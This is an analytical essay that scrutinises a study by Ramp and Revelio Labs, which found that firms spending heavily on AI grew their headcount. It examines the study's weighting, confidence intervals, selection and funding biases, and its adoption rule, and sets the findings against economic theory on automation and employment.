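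The monthly figures look too high to average 10%, the headline figure. Joining the six published points with straight lines gives a rough value for every month from 0 to 24, and the simple average of those 25 values is about 0.19 log points, or 21%.

Most of the difference probably comes from how the authors weighted the months. They used what they call the "simple" average. According to RDocumentation, a collection of manuals for the statistical language R, the option with that name weights each estimate by the number of firms in the adoption group. Every group contributes to the early months, but only the earliest adopters contribute to the late ones. Heavy adopters from mid-2025, for example, add several months of small gaps to the average but no large ones.

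The paper does not show how many firms are included in each month's estimate, so an outsider cannot repeat the calculation exactly. As a rough check, if the number of firms fell in a straight line from all of them in the adoption month to almost none in month 24, the weighted average of the interpolated path would be about 0.116 log points, or 12%. Weighting of this kind would explain most of the gap between 21% and 10%, but perhaps not all of it.

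Both averages are valid. When an effect builds up over time, Callaway and Sant'Anna suggest averaging the estimates at each length of exposure and then weighting every length equally, which is close to the calculation that yields 21%. But that calculation gives a lot of weight to the late months, where the data are thinnest and the firms least typical. The authors give more weight to the months with the most data, which produces a smaller, less flattering number.

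The weighting affects what an employer can learn from the 10% figure. Much of the evidence behind it comes from firms that had been paying for AI for less than a year, and on the interpolated path the gap passes 10% between the seventh and eighth months. As a forecast for month 24, "10% over two years" would be far below the study's own estimate, which is itself too uncertain to use as a forecast.

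### Which kinds of job grew

The authors repeated the analysis for eight job functions. The intervals below follow from the published standard errors.

| Job function | Gap at heavy adopters | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10.3% | 4.6% to 16.3% |
| Administration | 7.8% | 3.4% to 12.3% |
| Engineering | 7.3% | 0.9% to 14.0% |
| Customer service | 6.3% | 1.2% to 11.6% |
| Marketing | 5.7% | −0.2% to 11.8% |
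| Science | 5.6% | 2.1% to 9.1% |
| Finance | 4.6% | −0.2% to 9.6% |
| Operations | 2.2% | −1.9% to 6.5% |

All eight estimates are positive, and five are statistically significant at the 5% level. Marketing and finance narrowly miss it. The authors write that operations was the only function in which heavy adopters "did not grow headcount". That is a little too strong, because the confidence interval for operations includes a gain of 6%.

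The order of the list is weak evidence of which teams grew fastest. Seven of the eight figures are lower than the 10.2% for total headcount, which looks odd because a firm can't grow by 10% if nearly all its parts grow by less. The likely reason is that the authors add one to each count before taking logarithms, which reduces the measured growth of small teams most. For example, a two-person finance team that grows by 10% shows a gain of only 6.7%. So sales may top the list partly because sales teams are larger than finance teams.

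Each function's share of total staff is a better guide, because shares don't need the extra one. Among heavy adopters, none of the eight shares changed by a statistically significant amount at the 5% level. Engineering's share fell by 0.6 percentage points and customer service's rose by 0.5, but both changes are within the range of chance or close to it. Heavy adopters seem to have become bigger without much change in the balance between departments. (The balance between junior and senior staff did shift, with entry-level headcount up 12%.)

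Customer service and programming are among the jobs most often named as replaceable by AI. If heavy AI users were replacing those workers faster than they hired others, those departments should have shrunk relative to the rest. Kharazian and colleagues report no strong correlation between how exposed to AI a function seems to be and how its headcount changed, though a moderate correlation would be hard to detect with only eight functions.

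The only hint of substitution is among light adopters, where customer service's share of staff fell by 0.27 percentage points. The fall is statistically significant, but the authors tested more than sixty combinations of outcome and group in their tables of headcounts and shares, and about three in sixty would look significant by chance even if AI had no effect. The number of customer service workers at light adopters fell by 2.0%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Light adopters' clearest gain was a 4.1% rise in staff with doctorates, which could also be due to chance.

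### Which industries grew

The industry results are far less even.

| Sector group | Gap at heavy adopters | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 13.4% | 1.2% to 27% |
| Professional and technical services | 7.1% | −2.7% to 18% |
| Health, education and public services | 5.3% | −21% to 40% |
| Industry, trade, logistics and resources | −0.5% | −8.7% to 8.5% |
| Consumer, administrative, real estate and other services | −1.2% | −8.8% to 7.1% |
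| Finance and insurance | −3.0% | −17% to 13% |

Only the Information sector has a statistically significant gain, and by a modest margin. Even if there were no effect in any of the six sector groups, there would be about a one in four chance of at least one passing the 5% test by luck. But most people would have expected a gain in Information first, and heavy adopters there had shown no sign of growing faster than other firms before they adopted AI.

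The authors conclude that the gains are "concentrated in Information", but the estimates are too rough to show that Information differs from professional services, since the difference between the two is smaller than its standard error. The interval for health and education is so wide that it is almost uninformative. The clearest negative findings are for the two groups that cover manufacturing, trade, logistics and most consumer services. The upper ends of their intervals are 8.5% and 7.1%, so the headline figure of 10.2% does not fit heavy adopters in those industries.

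The sector estimates are also hard to reconcile with the overall estimate of 0.097 log points. Information, finance and professional services together account for 63.8% of heavy adopters. Even if all of those firms were in Information, and all the others were in health, education and public services, the firm-weighted average of the sector estimates would be only 0.099 log points. The average for the actual mix of firms must be lower. If the 63.8% were split evenly between Information and professional services, with no effect elsewhere, it would be about 6%. The paper does not discuss the mismatch. Running each sector separately leaves fewer comparison firms and may change which months the authors could estimate, which might explain it.

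### The larger gap with firms that never adopted

The gap with never-adopters is 12.6% for heavy adopters and 6.5% for light ones. These estimates are more precise than the preferred ones, with standard errors of 0.015 and 0.011, because the comparison group has almost 16,000 firms. Both groups also have significantly more staff than never-adopters in all eight job functions. The study includes these results only "for completeness", since adopters were already outgrowing never-adopters before buying any AI.

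The result for light adopters depends heavily on the comparison group. They had no detectable gain in headcount compared with firms that would soon adopt AI, but a 6.5% gain compared with firms that never did. Someone who saw only the second result could have reported, with high statistical confidence, that spending even a few dollars per employee on AI leads to hiring.

Switching between the two comparison groups changes the result for heavy adopters only slightly, from 10.2% to 12.6%. Both figures would still be misleading if heavy adopters tended to buy AI just as they were about to expand, because neither comparison would correct for that timing.

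Revelio Labs' July tracker, which identifies adopters from job advertisements for people to integrate AI into the business, has the same problem. Revelio reports that adopters' headcount grew 27% more than non-adopters', but adds that adopters were already growing faster beforehand. The 27% is more comparable to the 12.6% than to the 10.2%, though the definition of adoption and the period still differ.

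### Where summaries go further than the results

PYMNTS's *Heavy AI Spenders Are Adding Workers, Not Cutting Them* reported that "AI adopters saw headcount rise 10.2%", and then attributed the gains entirely to heavy spenders. Both claims can't be right, because heavy spenders are only 30% of adopters. If they gained 10.2% and the rest gained nothing, adopters as a whole gained much less. Weighting the estimates for the two groups by the number of firms in each gives about 2.5% for all adopters, with an interval from roughly zero to 5%. On that rough calculation, adopters grew slightly faster, if at all, than firms that had not yet adopted AI.

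The paper's advice to engineers worried about their jobs, that "the firms adopting AI are hiring engineers faster, not slower", has the same flaw. Heavy adopters did end up with 7.3% more engineers, or about 0.6 of an engineer at the average firm. But light adopters, which are more numerous and employ far more engineers, had 0.4% fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Kharazian also wrote that there is a "minimum threshold" of AI use below which firms see no gains. The paper's conclusion makes a similar point, but the study did not test for a threshold. It has results for only two broad groups, which could differ in the same way if the gain rose smoothly with spending or depended on being a small firm. Separate results for the middle third would have been a first step toward testing the claim.

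The most consequential overstatement is about layoffs. The paper concludes that its preferred results "show no evidence that AI adoption is producing layoffs", and Big Technology put "More Hiring, Not Layoffs" in its headline. But the study measured net headcount, the number of people at a firm after all arrivals and departures. In these data, a firm that lays off ten support agents and hires thirteen salespeople looks the same as a firm that hires three people and lays off nobody. Averages also hide differences between firms, so some heavy adopters may have cut a third of their staff while others doubled theirs.

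The results also can't explain what happened at the companies in the news. Big Technology contrasted the study with Block, the payments company whose chief executive cited AI when he laid off 40% of the staff, and TechRadar contrasted it with Salesforce and Amazon. The gains are at firms with 27 employees on average. The authors write that some chief executives blame layoffs on AI "even though our firm-level evidence says the opposite", but that evidence is an average for small, fast-growing firms, and the layoffs were at some of the largest employers in the country. The study therefore can't show that those executives are using AI as an excuse, though they may well be.

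The June paper reports only headcounts and shares of headcount. Its authors note that Revelio's career histories can also measure hiring and attrition, so they could use the same data to look at layoffs more directly and see whether heavy adopters hired more people, lost fewer, or replaced some workers with others.

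## Did the AI spending cause the hiring?

The study cannot settle whether AI spending caused the hiring. Its evidence makes it unlikely that heavy adopters were just continuing a long-standing pattern of growing faster than similar firms. It does much less to rule out that firms buy AI when they are about to expand for some other reason. Kharazian and colleagues mostly avoid claiming causation, but they also call their preferred comparison "the main causal design", so journalists' causal reading has some basis in the paper.

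Published criticism has mostly been about how firms that adopted AI differ from other firms, a problem the authors also raise. The objections about the adoption rule, the changing set of firms and the size of the effect come from analyzing the study's design, and outsiders can't test most of them without the data.

### Is there a comparison at all?

Paul Roetzer, the founder of SmarterX, objected on his company's podcast that fast-growing firms have always hired people, so the study should ask whether they are hiring at the rate they would have three years ago. A company growing 40% might now add 30 employees where it once would have added 300. SmarterX quotes him as saying "this research is basically meaningless" without an answer to that question.

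The study compares heavy adopters with firms that would later become heavy adopters, over the same months. The SmarterX article leaves this comparison out. If high interest rates made every start-up hire less in 2025 than in 2022, that would lower hiring in both groups and cancel out in the comparison.

But Roetzer is also partly asking how many people a firm hires for a given amount of business growth. Suppose a 20-person start-up's sales would have stayed flat without AI, but with AI it doubles them by hiring ten people, when doubling used to take twenty hires. AI has then added ten jobs at the firm, even though each extra dollar of sales needs half as many new people. The study has no sales figures, so it can't measure hiring per dollar of sales growth. But someone who wants to know whether AI adds or removes jobs at the firms that buy it needs to know its effect on total headcount.

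The study compares heavy AI adopters with future heavy adopters, and both groups are mostly small firms. In a thread titled *Ramp data shows heavy AI adopters hire more*, a reader on the forum Tildes wrote that heavy adopters are small and that small firms can grow faster in percentage terms. That would be a good objection if the comparison firms were large.

Some economists have cited the result no more cautiously than the press. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 briefing from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites the 10% figure twice without mentioning selection, and once calls it "an effect". Both times it attributes the growth to adopters in general, although in one passage it adds that the heaviest spenders drove it.

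A comparison exists, so the dispute should be about whether it is the right one. The choice of comparison can matter a great deal. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compared Danish firms with their own earlier growth paths and found that adopters fell behind, though it also covered different firms and defined adoption differently from the Ramp and Revelio Labs study.

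### A funding round can start both

For years, young companies added staff as they raised capital, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*. If a start-up spends some of that capital on AI, its headcount will rise after adoption whether or not the AI is useful.

Venture capital funds had backed about a third of adopters, enough for funding to affect the results. Kharazian wrote in his letter on Ramp's website that who funded a firm predicts AI adoption better than its sector does. The study's preferred model adjusts for sector but not for funding.

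The authors compare heavy adopters with future heavy adopters, so both groups probably include many venture-backed start-ups. That is a good answer to the complaint that start-ups differ from ordinary businesses, but the paper does not report how many heavy adopters had venture backing, or whether those that adopted in 2023 had as much of it as those that adopted in 2025. The authors also report that further controls did little to improve the match between the groups before adoption, but they do not report how those controls affected the 10.2% figure.

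Neither reply deals with the timing of a funding round. For example, two software start-ups might each have 20 employees for a year. The first then raises $5 million in March, buys coding agents in April and grows to 30 people by the following March. The second stays at 20 to make its cash last until it raises $5 million a year after the first, then buys agents and grows in the same way. The firms match on sector, past growth, venture backing and eventual AI intensity. The study would still find a 50% gap between them and date it from the first firm's adoption of AI, even if nobody used the coding agents.

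Comparing the firms in the months before adoption would not reveal a problem, because neither firm was growing then. The gap would also open gradually, since a start-up needs time to fill newly budgeted jobs. Kharazian and colleagues suggest that the gradual rise in their results reflects a "learning curve" as staff work out how to use the tools, but months of recruiting after a funding round would produce a similar rise.

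Funding alone could produce the study's 10.2% result if a quarter of heavy adopters bought AI just after raising money, and the money gave those firms an average of 47% more staff than they would otherwise have had. At a 27-person firm, that means an average of about 13 extra people over the period, which is a lot to expect from funding alone. If the money instead gave them 20% more staff, it would account for nearly half of the result. Large new contracts and product launches could add to this in the same way. On these rough numbers, it seems more likely that the 10.2% overstates AI's effect than that AI had no effect.

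Kharazian and colleagues could take firms that raised money in the same quarter and test whether the ones that then bought AI grew more. They could get the dates of funding rounds from the databases Crunchbase and PitchBook. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) linked these databases to Revelio's workforce data for 94,789 US start-ups, with the date and usually the size of each round.

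A model that adjusted for funding rounds would have to include only those that closed before the firm adopted AI, because AI may itself help a firm raise money. Gupta and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, start-ups with more work that AI could do became more likely to receive venture funding, an increase equal to 21% of the earlier average. If AI helps a firm win a later round and the firm spends the money on staff, those jobs are part of AI's effect, and adjusting for that round would wrongly remove them.

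### What the three flagged months show

The study found differences larger than chance would readily explain in three of the 11 pre-adoption months for heavy adopters, and in none for light adopters. With 11 independent tests, chance alone would produce three or more such differences less than 2% of the time.

The tests are not independent, however. The method compares every earlier month with the last month before adoption, so if headcount was unusual in that one month, several others would look odd too. The number of flags also does not show whether heavy adopters had been growing faster or slower than the comparison firms, or by how much, and the paper gives those details only in a chart. If heavy adopters had been growing faster, the 10.2% probably includes some growth that would have happened anyway. If they had been growing more slowly, the estimate might be too low, or it might include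 a recovery from a temporary dip.

Faster growth that was already under way at a steady rate before adoption can't explain most of the result. The gap between heavy adopters and the comparison firms grew by about 0.016 log points a month over the first year after adoption. If it had grown at that rate beforehand, heavy adopters would have been about 16% smaller relative to the comparison firms 11 months earlier, and the authors would have flagged most of the months in between. The gap also barely moved in the first three months after adoption, when a steady trend would have kept widening it. Kharazian made this argument in his interview with Dunham, saying that "even when we compare firms that are growing at similar rates", growth accelerates after adoption.

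Several of the detailed results have fewer problems than the total. Heavy adopters gained sales staff, customer service staff and entry-level engineers, and the authors flagged no earlier months for any of these groups or for the Information sector. They flagged three for professional and technical services, so some of the problem with the total may come from businesses such as consultancies and law firms.

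The Information sector result is the paper's best evidence for a causal effect, but the lack of a detected difference before adoption is less reassuring than it seems. The sector has far fewer firms than the full sample, and the standard error of its main estimate is more than twice as large. An early difference large enough to detect among all heavy adopters could easily be missed among Information firms alone. The lack of an early difference among light adopters is more convincing because their estimates are precise.

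Even a perfect match between the groups in the past would not prove that they would have kept moving together. The two start-ups with different funding dates moved together until one received its funding.

### A rule that may select moments of growth

Hiring can push a firm's AI bill up to the $100 a month that counts as adoption. If a company pays $20 a month for each of its four engineers to use a chatbot, it spends $80 and does not count as an adopter. If it hires a fifth engineer, the bill reaches $100, and the study would record that the company adopted AI in the month it grew, even though its attitude to AI had not changed.

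In 2026, economists argued over a similar rule used in a study of scientific output. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues had reported in *Science* that researchers post more preprints after they start using language models. They dated each researcher's adoption to the first month in which detection software flagged one of their abstracts as partly machine-written. In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) pointed out that a researcher who posts more papers has more chances to be flagged. If the software flags one paper in ten at random, a month with one paper has a 10% chance of counting as the adoption month, and a month with five papers has a 41% chance.

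The rule also distorts the month before adoption, which serves as the baseline. By definition, that month has no flagged papers, so it tends to have few papers overall. Output then appears to rise after adoption only because it returns to normal. With one paper in ten flagged at random, the basic model shows a lasting false rise of about 11%.

Renault and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100,000 researchers whose output never changed. The rule produced a statistically significant increase after adoption in 99.8% of tests, compared with 4.9% when they assigned adoption months at random. They then replaced the AI detector with a search for the ordinary words "data", "paper" and "find" in real preprints. Output rose as much after the first "adoption" of these words as it had with the detector. Newer statistical methods for staggered adoption did not solve the problem, because it came from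 how the researchers had dated adoption.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, replied in August that the distortion was "real but bounded". They compared their detector with a random flag that went off equally often, and output still rose by 0.119 log points more with the detector. They also found an increase in four other designs that avoid the problem. But they accepted that none of these tests accounts for researchers choosing whether and when to adopt LLMs.

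The problem is probably milder in the Ramp-Revelio study. In the preprint data, output jumped in the adoption month. If firms typically crossed the $100 line by hiring, headcount would also jump that month, and the gap would remain because new employees usually stay. But heavy adopters were only 0.3% ahead in the adoption month and 2% ahead three months later. The line also matters less for firms that spend heavily. A 27-person firm that only just reaches $100 pays $3.70 per employee, close to the light adopters' average of $2.78, so it would probably be in the light group.

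A second concern is how the study sorted firms into heavy and light adopters. Its score divides AI spending by headcount from before adoption, so quick hiring afterwards can raise it. Suppose a 20-person firm pays $20 a month per person and hires ten people during those three months, so that its bill goes from $400 to $500 to $600. Its score is $25 per employee instead of $20 only because it grew. Errors in Revelio's headcount estimates can have a similar effect. If Revelio counts 18 employees at a 20-person firm in the month before adoption, the firm looks like a heavier AI user than it is, and it appears to grow when the estimate returns to 20. The small gap at month three limits how much quick hiring or short-lived errors could have distorted the result, but an error that took a year to correct itself would be harder to spot.

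### Which firms remain in the comparison

The adoption rule could also bias the results gradually. If growth prompts firms to buy AI, the fastest-growing firms keep leaving the comparison group, so slower-growing firms make up more and more of it.

For example, suppose AI has no effect on hiring, and 100 firms start January with 20 employees each and no AI. During the year, half of them win a large contract, grow to 24 employees and buy AI for their new teams. By December, the only firms still without AI are the 50 that stayed at 20. Similar firms that bought AI in January won contracts at the same rate, so they average 22 employees by December. The study's method would compare 22 with 20 and find a gap of about 10%.

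This gap would start near zero and widen over time, like the one in the study, because growing firms would keep leaving the comparison group. The check on earlier months would not reveal it either, since neither group had adopted AI yet. The size of the bias depends on how strongly hiring and AI purchases are correlated, which the paper does not report.

In one of their alternative designs, Kusumegi and colleagues kept later adopters in the comparison group even after those researchers had adopted AI. This tends to understate any true effect, because the comparison group eventually benefits from AI as well, but they still found about 7% more output among the earlier adopters. If Kharazian and colleagues used the same design and heavy adopters still came out well ahead, selective departures from the comparison group could no longer explain the gap.

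Other firms leave the data because they are in trouble and fall below the minimum of five employees or $5,000 a month in Ramp spending. Suppose eight out of ten adopters grow from 20 employees to 22, while the other two shrink from 20 to four. The average across all ten falls to 18.4, but the study would include only the eight that grew and would report growth of 10%. If two out of ten comparison firms also shrank below the minimum, the omissions would roughly cancel out.

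The filters may not exclude failures equally among AI adopters and non-adopters, and the bias could go either way. AI users might take bigger risks and fail more often, in which case the filters would exclude more failures among adopters and make AI look better than it is. But AI bills count towards the $5,000 monthly minimum, so a struggling firm that spends $4,500 a month on everything else stays in the sample if it also spends $900 on AI, and drops out if it spends nothing on AI. That keeps more of the adopters' bad months in the data and makes AI look worse than it is.

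The comparison firms also had to survive to be included, because a future heavy adopter must last long enough to adopt AI and then pay for it for three months. Heavy adopters can fail after their third month, and the study includes their decline until they fall below the filters. This would make the 10.2% too low, the opposite of the bias from fast growers leaving the group. Nobody can tell which bias is larger without knowing how many firms left each group and why. Revelio counts a firm's staff whether or not the firm uses Ramp, so the authors could follow every adopter and comparison firm after it stopped spending and see whether the result changes.

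Competition could also affect the firms that remain, if Brynjolfsson is right that adopters can take business from firms without AI. Suppose two rivals each have 20 employees, and the one with AI takes enough business from the other that one job moves with it. The adopter now has 21 employees and its rival 19, so the adopter is 10.5% larger than its rival but has grown by only 5%. The study would then overstate AI's effect on the adopter itself, but such cases are probably uncommon because a typical 27-person adopter will have few direct competitors among the study's other heavy adopters.

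### Can so little spending do so much?

Heavy adopters initially spent $33.67 per employee on AI each month, only about 0.3% of average pay at those firms. Yet 18 months later, they had 32% more staff than the comparison firms.

A cheap tool can be worth far more than it costs, but the implied growth in output is striking. SIEPR's briefing reports that an AI assistant made support agents at one large call centre 15% more productive. A heavy adopter with 32% more staff, each 15% more productive, would produce about 52% more than it would have without AI. Some start-ups do grow that quickly, but a new product or new funding would explain such growth at least as naturally as faster work by existing staff.

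The best reply is that early spending identifies firms that later use AI much more deeply. The close correlation between early and later spending fits this, but it shows only that firms kept roughly the same ranking, not that they all came to spend a lot. The paper doesn't report the later amounts. If spending rose tenfold, it would still be only about 3% of pay, but that is enough to buy coding agents for a whole engineering team, which makes the effect easier to believe. In that case, though, the $33.67 indicates what kind of firm is spending it, and another employer couldn't expect the same effect just by spending that amount.

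AI spending may also be a sign that a firm sells AI. The study counts rented graphics processors, model hosting and API tokens as AI spending. A start-up that builds a chatbot for dentists needs tokens to run its product, and its bill starts when it begins to build the product. If demand for AI products rises, the start-up hires, but its staff may be no more productive than anyone else's. An accountancy firm that spent the same amount on AI would have no reason to expect the same growth. The authors treat API purchases as a mark of advanced use, and their adjustment for sector can't separate AI companies from other software companies. Gupta and colleagues checked that start-ups switching to AI products did not drive the results of their own study. The Ramp-Revelio paper reports no such check, though Ramp's records of what each firm buys should make a rough version possible. The authors could,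 for instance, drop firms that spend most of their AI budget on processors and tokens.

### Does the lack of growth at light adopters help?

Kharazian and colleagues argue that the contrast between heavy and light adopters "strengthens our interpretation". Heavy adopters grew more than light adopters, as one would expect if AI causes growth.

Comparing heavy and light adopters gives weaker evidence that AI spending caused the hiring than a medical trial would, because doctors in a trial assign the doses. These firms chose how much to spend on AI, and the heavy adopters were already very different from the light ones. If small, ambitious start-ups tend to buy a lot of AI and also to expand soon afterwards, heavy adopters would grow faster than light ones even if AI had no effect on hiring.

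Light adopters are a more useful test of the method. They also chose when to start paying for AI, and the study used the same adoption rule, filters and type of comparison for them. If that choice of timing or those methods reliably produced false growth, light adopters should show some of it, but their estimate is close to zero with a fairly narrow margin of error. This counts against the idea that firms of every kind buy AI just before they expand, and against a large error built into the $100 rule.

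It does less to rule out other explanations for hiring at the heavy adopters. One extra hire adds 4% to the headcount of a 27-person firm but 0.5% to that of a 193-person firm, so hiring that barely changes the average for light adopters could dominate the average for heavy ones. Funding rounds probably also matter far more at small start-ups. Expansion plans could therefore still explain the hiring if they matter mainly at small, fast-growing firms, as one would expect.

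EconPapers listed no revision or follow-up to the study as of 22 July. Ramp already has the records for a better test, modelled on the one Renault and colleagues ran with ordinary words. The authors could apply the same $100 rule and ranking by spending per employee to a product that nobody expects to transform a business, such as video-call or design software. If heavy buyers of that software also pulled 10% ahead over the following two years, AI would not be needed to explain the growth at heavy AI users.

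## Why might a firm that uses AI heavily hire more people?

AI can both reduce and increase the number of people a firm needs. A firm whose software drafts contracts or tests programs needs less human work for each contract or program (the replacement effect). The savings may also let the firm cut prices or improve its product, and if it then sells more, it needs more people (the expansion effect). Headcount rises if the expansion effect is larger than the replacement effect.

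The arithmetic follows from a simple identity:

employment = labour per unit of output × output

Suppose 20 people at a translation agency handle 1,000 documents a month, and AI cuts the labour per document by 20%. The agency could then handle the same 1,000 documents with 16 people, or 1,250 documents (1,000 × 20/16) with all 20. It would need more staff only if its output grew by more than 25%. At 1,400 documents a month, it would need 22 or 23 people.

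How easily a firm can find that extra business depends on its costs and its market. If wages make up 70% of the agency's costs, a 20% saving in labour reduces total costs by 14%, before it pays for the AI. Even if it passes on the whole saving, the 14% price cut has to bring in 25% more work. At a wholesaler where wages are 10% of costs, the same saving in labour would cut prices by only 2%, which is very unlikely to raise sales by 25%. A small firm also has more room to grow than one that already serves most of its market, partly because it can take customers from its rivals. This makes it less surprising that the Ramp-Revelio study found its clearest growth at small firms and in the Information sector, since wages are usually the main cost of producing software.

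The heavy adopters had 10.2% more staff than the comparison firms. If AI had cut their labour per unit of output by 20%, their output would have to be about 38% higher than it would have been without AI (1.102/0.8). If AI had replaced very little labour, a much smaller rise in output would account for the extra staff.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the standard account of these effects. They analyze tasks instead of whole jobs. Making a product takes many tasks, and a firm assigns each one to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines. It also makes the product cheaper, so the firm sells more and needs more people for the tasks it has not automated. New technology can also create tasks for people, such as checking code that an AI agent wrote.

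In this account, technology harms workers most when it is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" technology. If a chatbot does $20 worth of a support agent's work for $19, the agent loses the work and the firm saves too little to cut its prices. If the chatbot costs $1, the agent still loses the work, but the firm has $19 to spend on lower prices or other staff.

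Economists used to expect computers to take over routine tasks and to make people more productive at the rest. Kharazian and colleagues point out that language models make this division less clear because they write, program and summarise, tasks that earlier automation left largely to people. They conclude that it is impossible to predict from theory alone whether a firm that adopts AI will end up with more staff or fewer.

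### Does AI do a few of a job's tasks or most of them?

AI's effect on hiring may depend on how its abilities are spread across a job. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) extended the task-based account to let workers move their time between tasks. A system that files expense reports takes over a small part of many jobs, and the people who used to file them can spend the time on more valuable work. A customer service chatbot can do a bit of everything a support agent does, so the agent has no other task to move to. In the model, even a mediocre chatbot therefore reduces demand for support agents.

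For a given level of productivity at the firm, the model's prediction for an occupation has roughly this form:

change in log employment ≈ −a × M + b × V

M is the average improvement in AI across the job's tasks, and V is the variance of that improvement. The numbers a and b are normally positive and depend on how easily software replaces labour and how easily workers can switch tasks.

Suppose a job has five equally important tasks. One AI product makes each task 10% cheaper to do by software. Another makes one task 50% cheaper and leaves the other four unchanged. M is 10% in both cases, but V is zero for the first product and 0.04 for the second, so the second is better for employment. The formula also implies that the effect can change direction as AI improves. If AI helps equally with every task it reaches, V is largest when AI reaches half of the tasks and returns to zero when AI reaches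 all of them, while M keeps rising. Coding tools could therefore raise demand for engineers while they handle only some of an engineer's work, then lower it as they take on more.

Hampole and colleagues tested the model with 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million job advertisements from Revelio Labs. They found AI projects, such as a fraud-forecasting model at JP Morgan, in employees' descriptions of their work and used language software to match each project to similar tasks in other occupations. A one-standard-deviation rise in an occupation's average exposure to AI cut its share of the firm's staff by about 14%, but a similar rise in the spread of exposure across tasks increased that share by 8%.

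Within firms, the best-paid and most exposed occupations shrank by about 3.5% relative to the lowest-paid. But firms that used AI also grew faster, which slightly more than offset this loss. To reduce the bias that arises because firms choose whether to adopt AI, the researchers predicted each firm's adoption from the growth of AI staff at the companies it usually recruited from. The Ramp-Revelio study makes no comparable adjustment.

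Their evidence covers publicly traded companies up to 2023, so it is mostly about older machine learning, such as models that predict credit risk. Those systems typically performed one narrow task. The coding agents and language models that heavy adopters buy can help with many more of a job's tasks, which may make them more likely to replace workers.

### What could the extra staff be doing?

Kharazian and colleagues suggest that cheaper programming makes expanding the whole company more profitable. If engineers finish a product in six months instead of twelve, the firm needs salespeople and support staff six months earlier. This would fit the growth at heavy adopters, which added sales and administrative staff as well as engineers.

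Other possible mechanisms the authors list are new business lines, more productive salespeople, faster internal analysis, better targeting and automated customer support. Automated support looks the least likely to be the main one, because heavy adopters ended up with more customer service staff. It could still have contributed if new customers added more work than the software saved.

Small firms might also gain in a way the authors do not list. A ten-person company needs contracts, accounts and a website whether it has 50 customers or 5,000. If AI does some of this work, the company saves a larger share of its budget than a big firm would, and it can spend the savings on staff. This would most help firms that already had profitable work for more people but could not afford to hire them.

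Nobody has yet tested these possibilities against one another in the Ramp and Revelio data. The paper concludes that "the mechanism remains unresolved" and that firms that have worked it out have no reason to tell anyone.

Anthropic, a very heavy user of AI, has published figures on itself. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents were working six hours for every hour the company's employees worked. The company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. But reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical employees half of their working week. Employees' attention had become the bottleneck, and they had begun to build tools for monitoring the agents. This is the kind of new task that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe, and a firm with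 plenty of customers might hire people to do it.

Wilmers and colleagues also followed individual employees and found that output rose as each one took up new tools. Following the same people over time is better than comparing keen users with reluctant ones, though people may take up a tool because they suddenly have more to do. Anthropic's growth is a poor guide to other firms' growth because it sells AI and would probably be hiring quickly even if its staff used none.

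### Why would hiring take months to pick up?

The gap between heavy adopters and the comparison firms became noticeable only 6 to 12 months after adoption. Kharazian and colleagues attribute the delay to a learning curve. An insurance broker, for example, might let its staff try out AI tools in the spring and rebuild its claims handling around the ones that worked in the summer. In the autumn, it could take on customers it previously had no capacity to serve and hire people to look after them.

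Individual workers can benefit much sooner than that. The paper cites an experiment in which AI cut the time professionals needed for a writing task by 40%. If the learning curve explains the delay, most of the learning must be about how to organise work. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues review earlier research that similarly found firms got little value from technologies with many uses, such as computers, until they had experimented and changed how they worked.

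Firms' use of AI can grow substantially after they first buy it. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed records from ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that employers manage centrally. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the amount of text it produced rose about sevenfold across all customers and nearly fourfold at organisations that had adopted it by June 2025. Those earlier adopters therefore accounted for more than half of the text produced in March.

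The researchers infer that firms "are still actively learning" how to fit AI into their work. That is plausible, and some of these firms had used the product for more than a year, so the learning may continue well beyond the first 12 months. But the amount of text is a rough measure of learning, because it also increases when an employer gives more people accounts or a new model writes longer answers. The study has no results on headcount, and its authors are OpenAI employees and two academics OpenAI paid as contractors.

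The learning curve seems to be only a partial explanation. The Ramp-Revelio study followed low-intensity adopters for slightly longer than heavy adopters, on average, and they showed no detectable growth. Kharazian and colleagues argue that, besides time, firms need to invest steadily and go beyond chat subscriptions, but they did not compare firms by the type of product they bought.

A better test would compare early and late adopters. A firm that began using AI in 2025 had better tools than one that began in 2023, and it could copy what others had worked out. If the delay comes from learning to use AI, it should be shorter for late adopters, but if it is just the time it takes to recruit after a funding round, it should be about the same for both groups. The authors could run this test with the data they already have.

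### Firms that stopped paying freelancers

Ramp's records also contain evidence of AI replacing workers. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) studied firms that had bought work through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in each of the first two quarters of 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November. More than half of the firms that had paid for such work in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on it three years later. By then, most were paying OpenAI or Anthropic.

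The two changes could have been unrelated, so Stevens sorted the firms into four groups by how much of their spending had gone to freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT's release. If AI replaces freelancers, the firms that relied on freelancers most should have cut that spending the most and bought the most AI. He used difference-in-differences to compare the groups before and after the release.

By the third quarter of 2025, the freelance share of spending had fallen by 15 percentage points more in the most reliant group than in the least reliant one, and the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic had risen by 0.8 points more. Stevens estimates that for every dollar they cut from freelance work, the most reliant firms spent about 3 cents more on AI and the next group spent 30 cents more. (The two rounded changes imply about 5 cents for the most reliant firms.) He thinks the true figure probably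 lies between the two estimates. At either one, AI would be far cheaper than the work it replaced, so it would not be a "so-so" technology.

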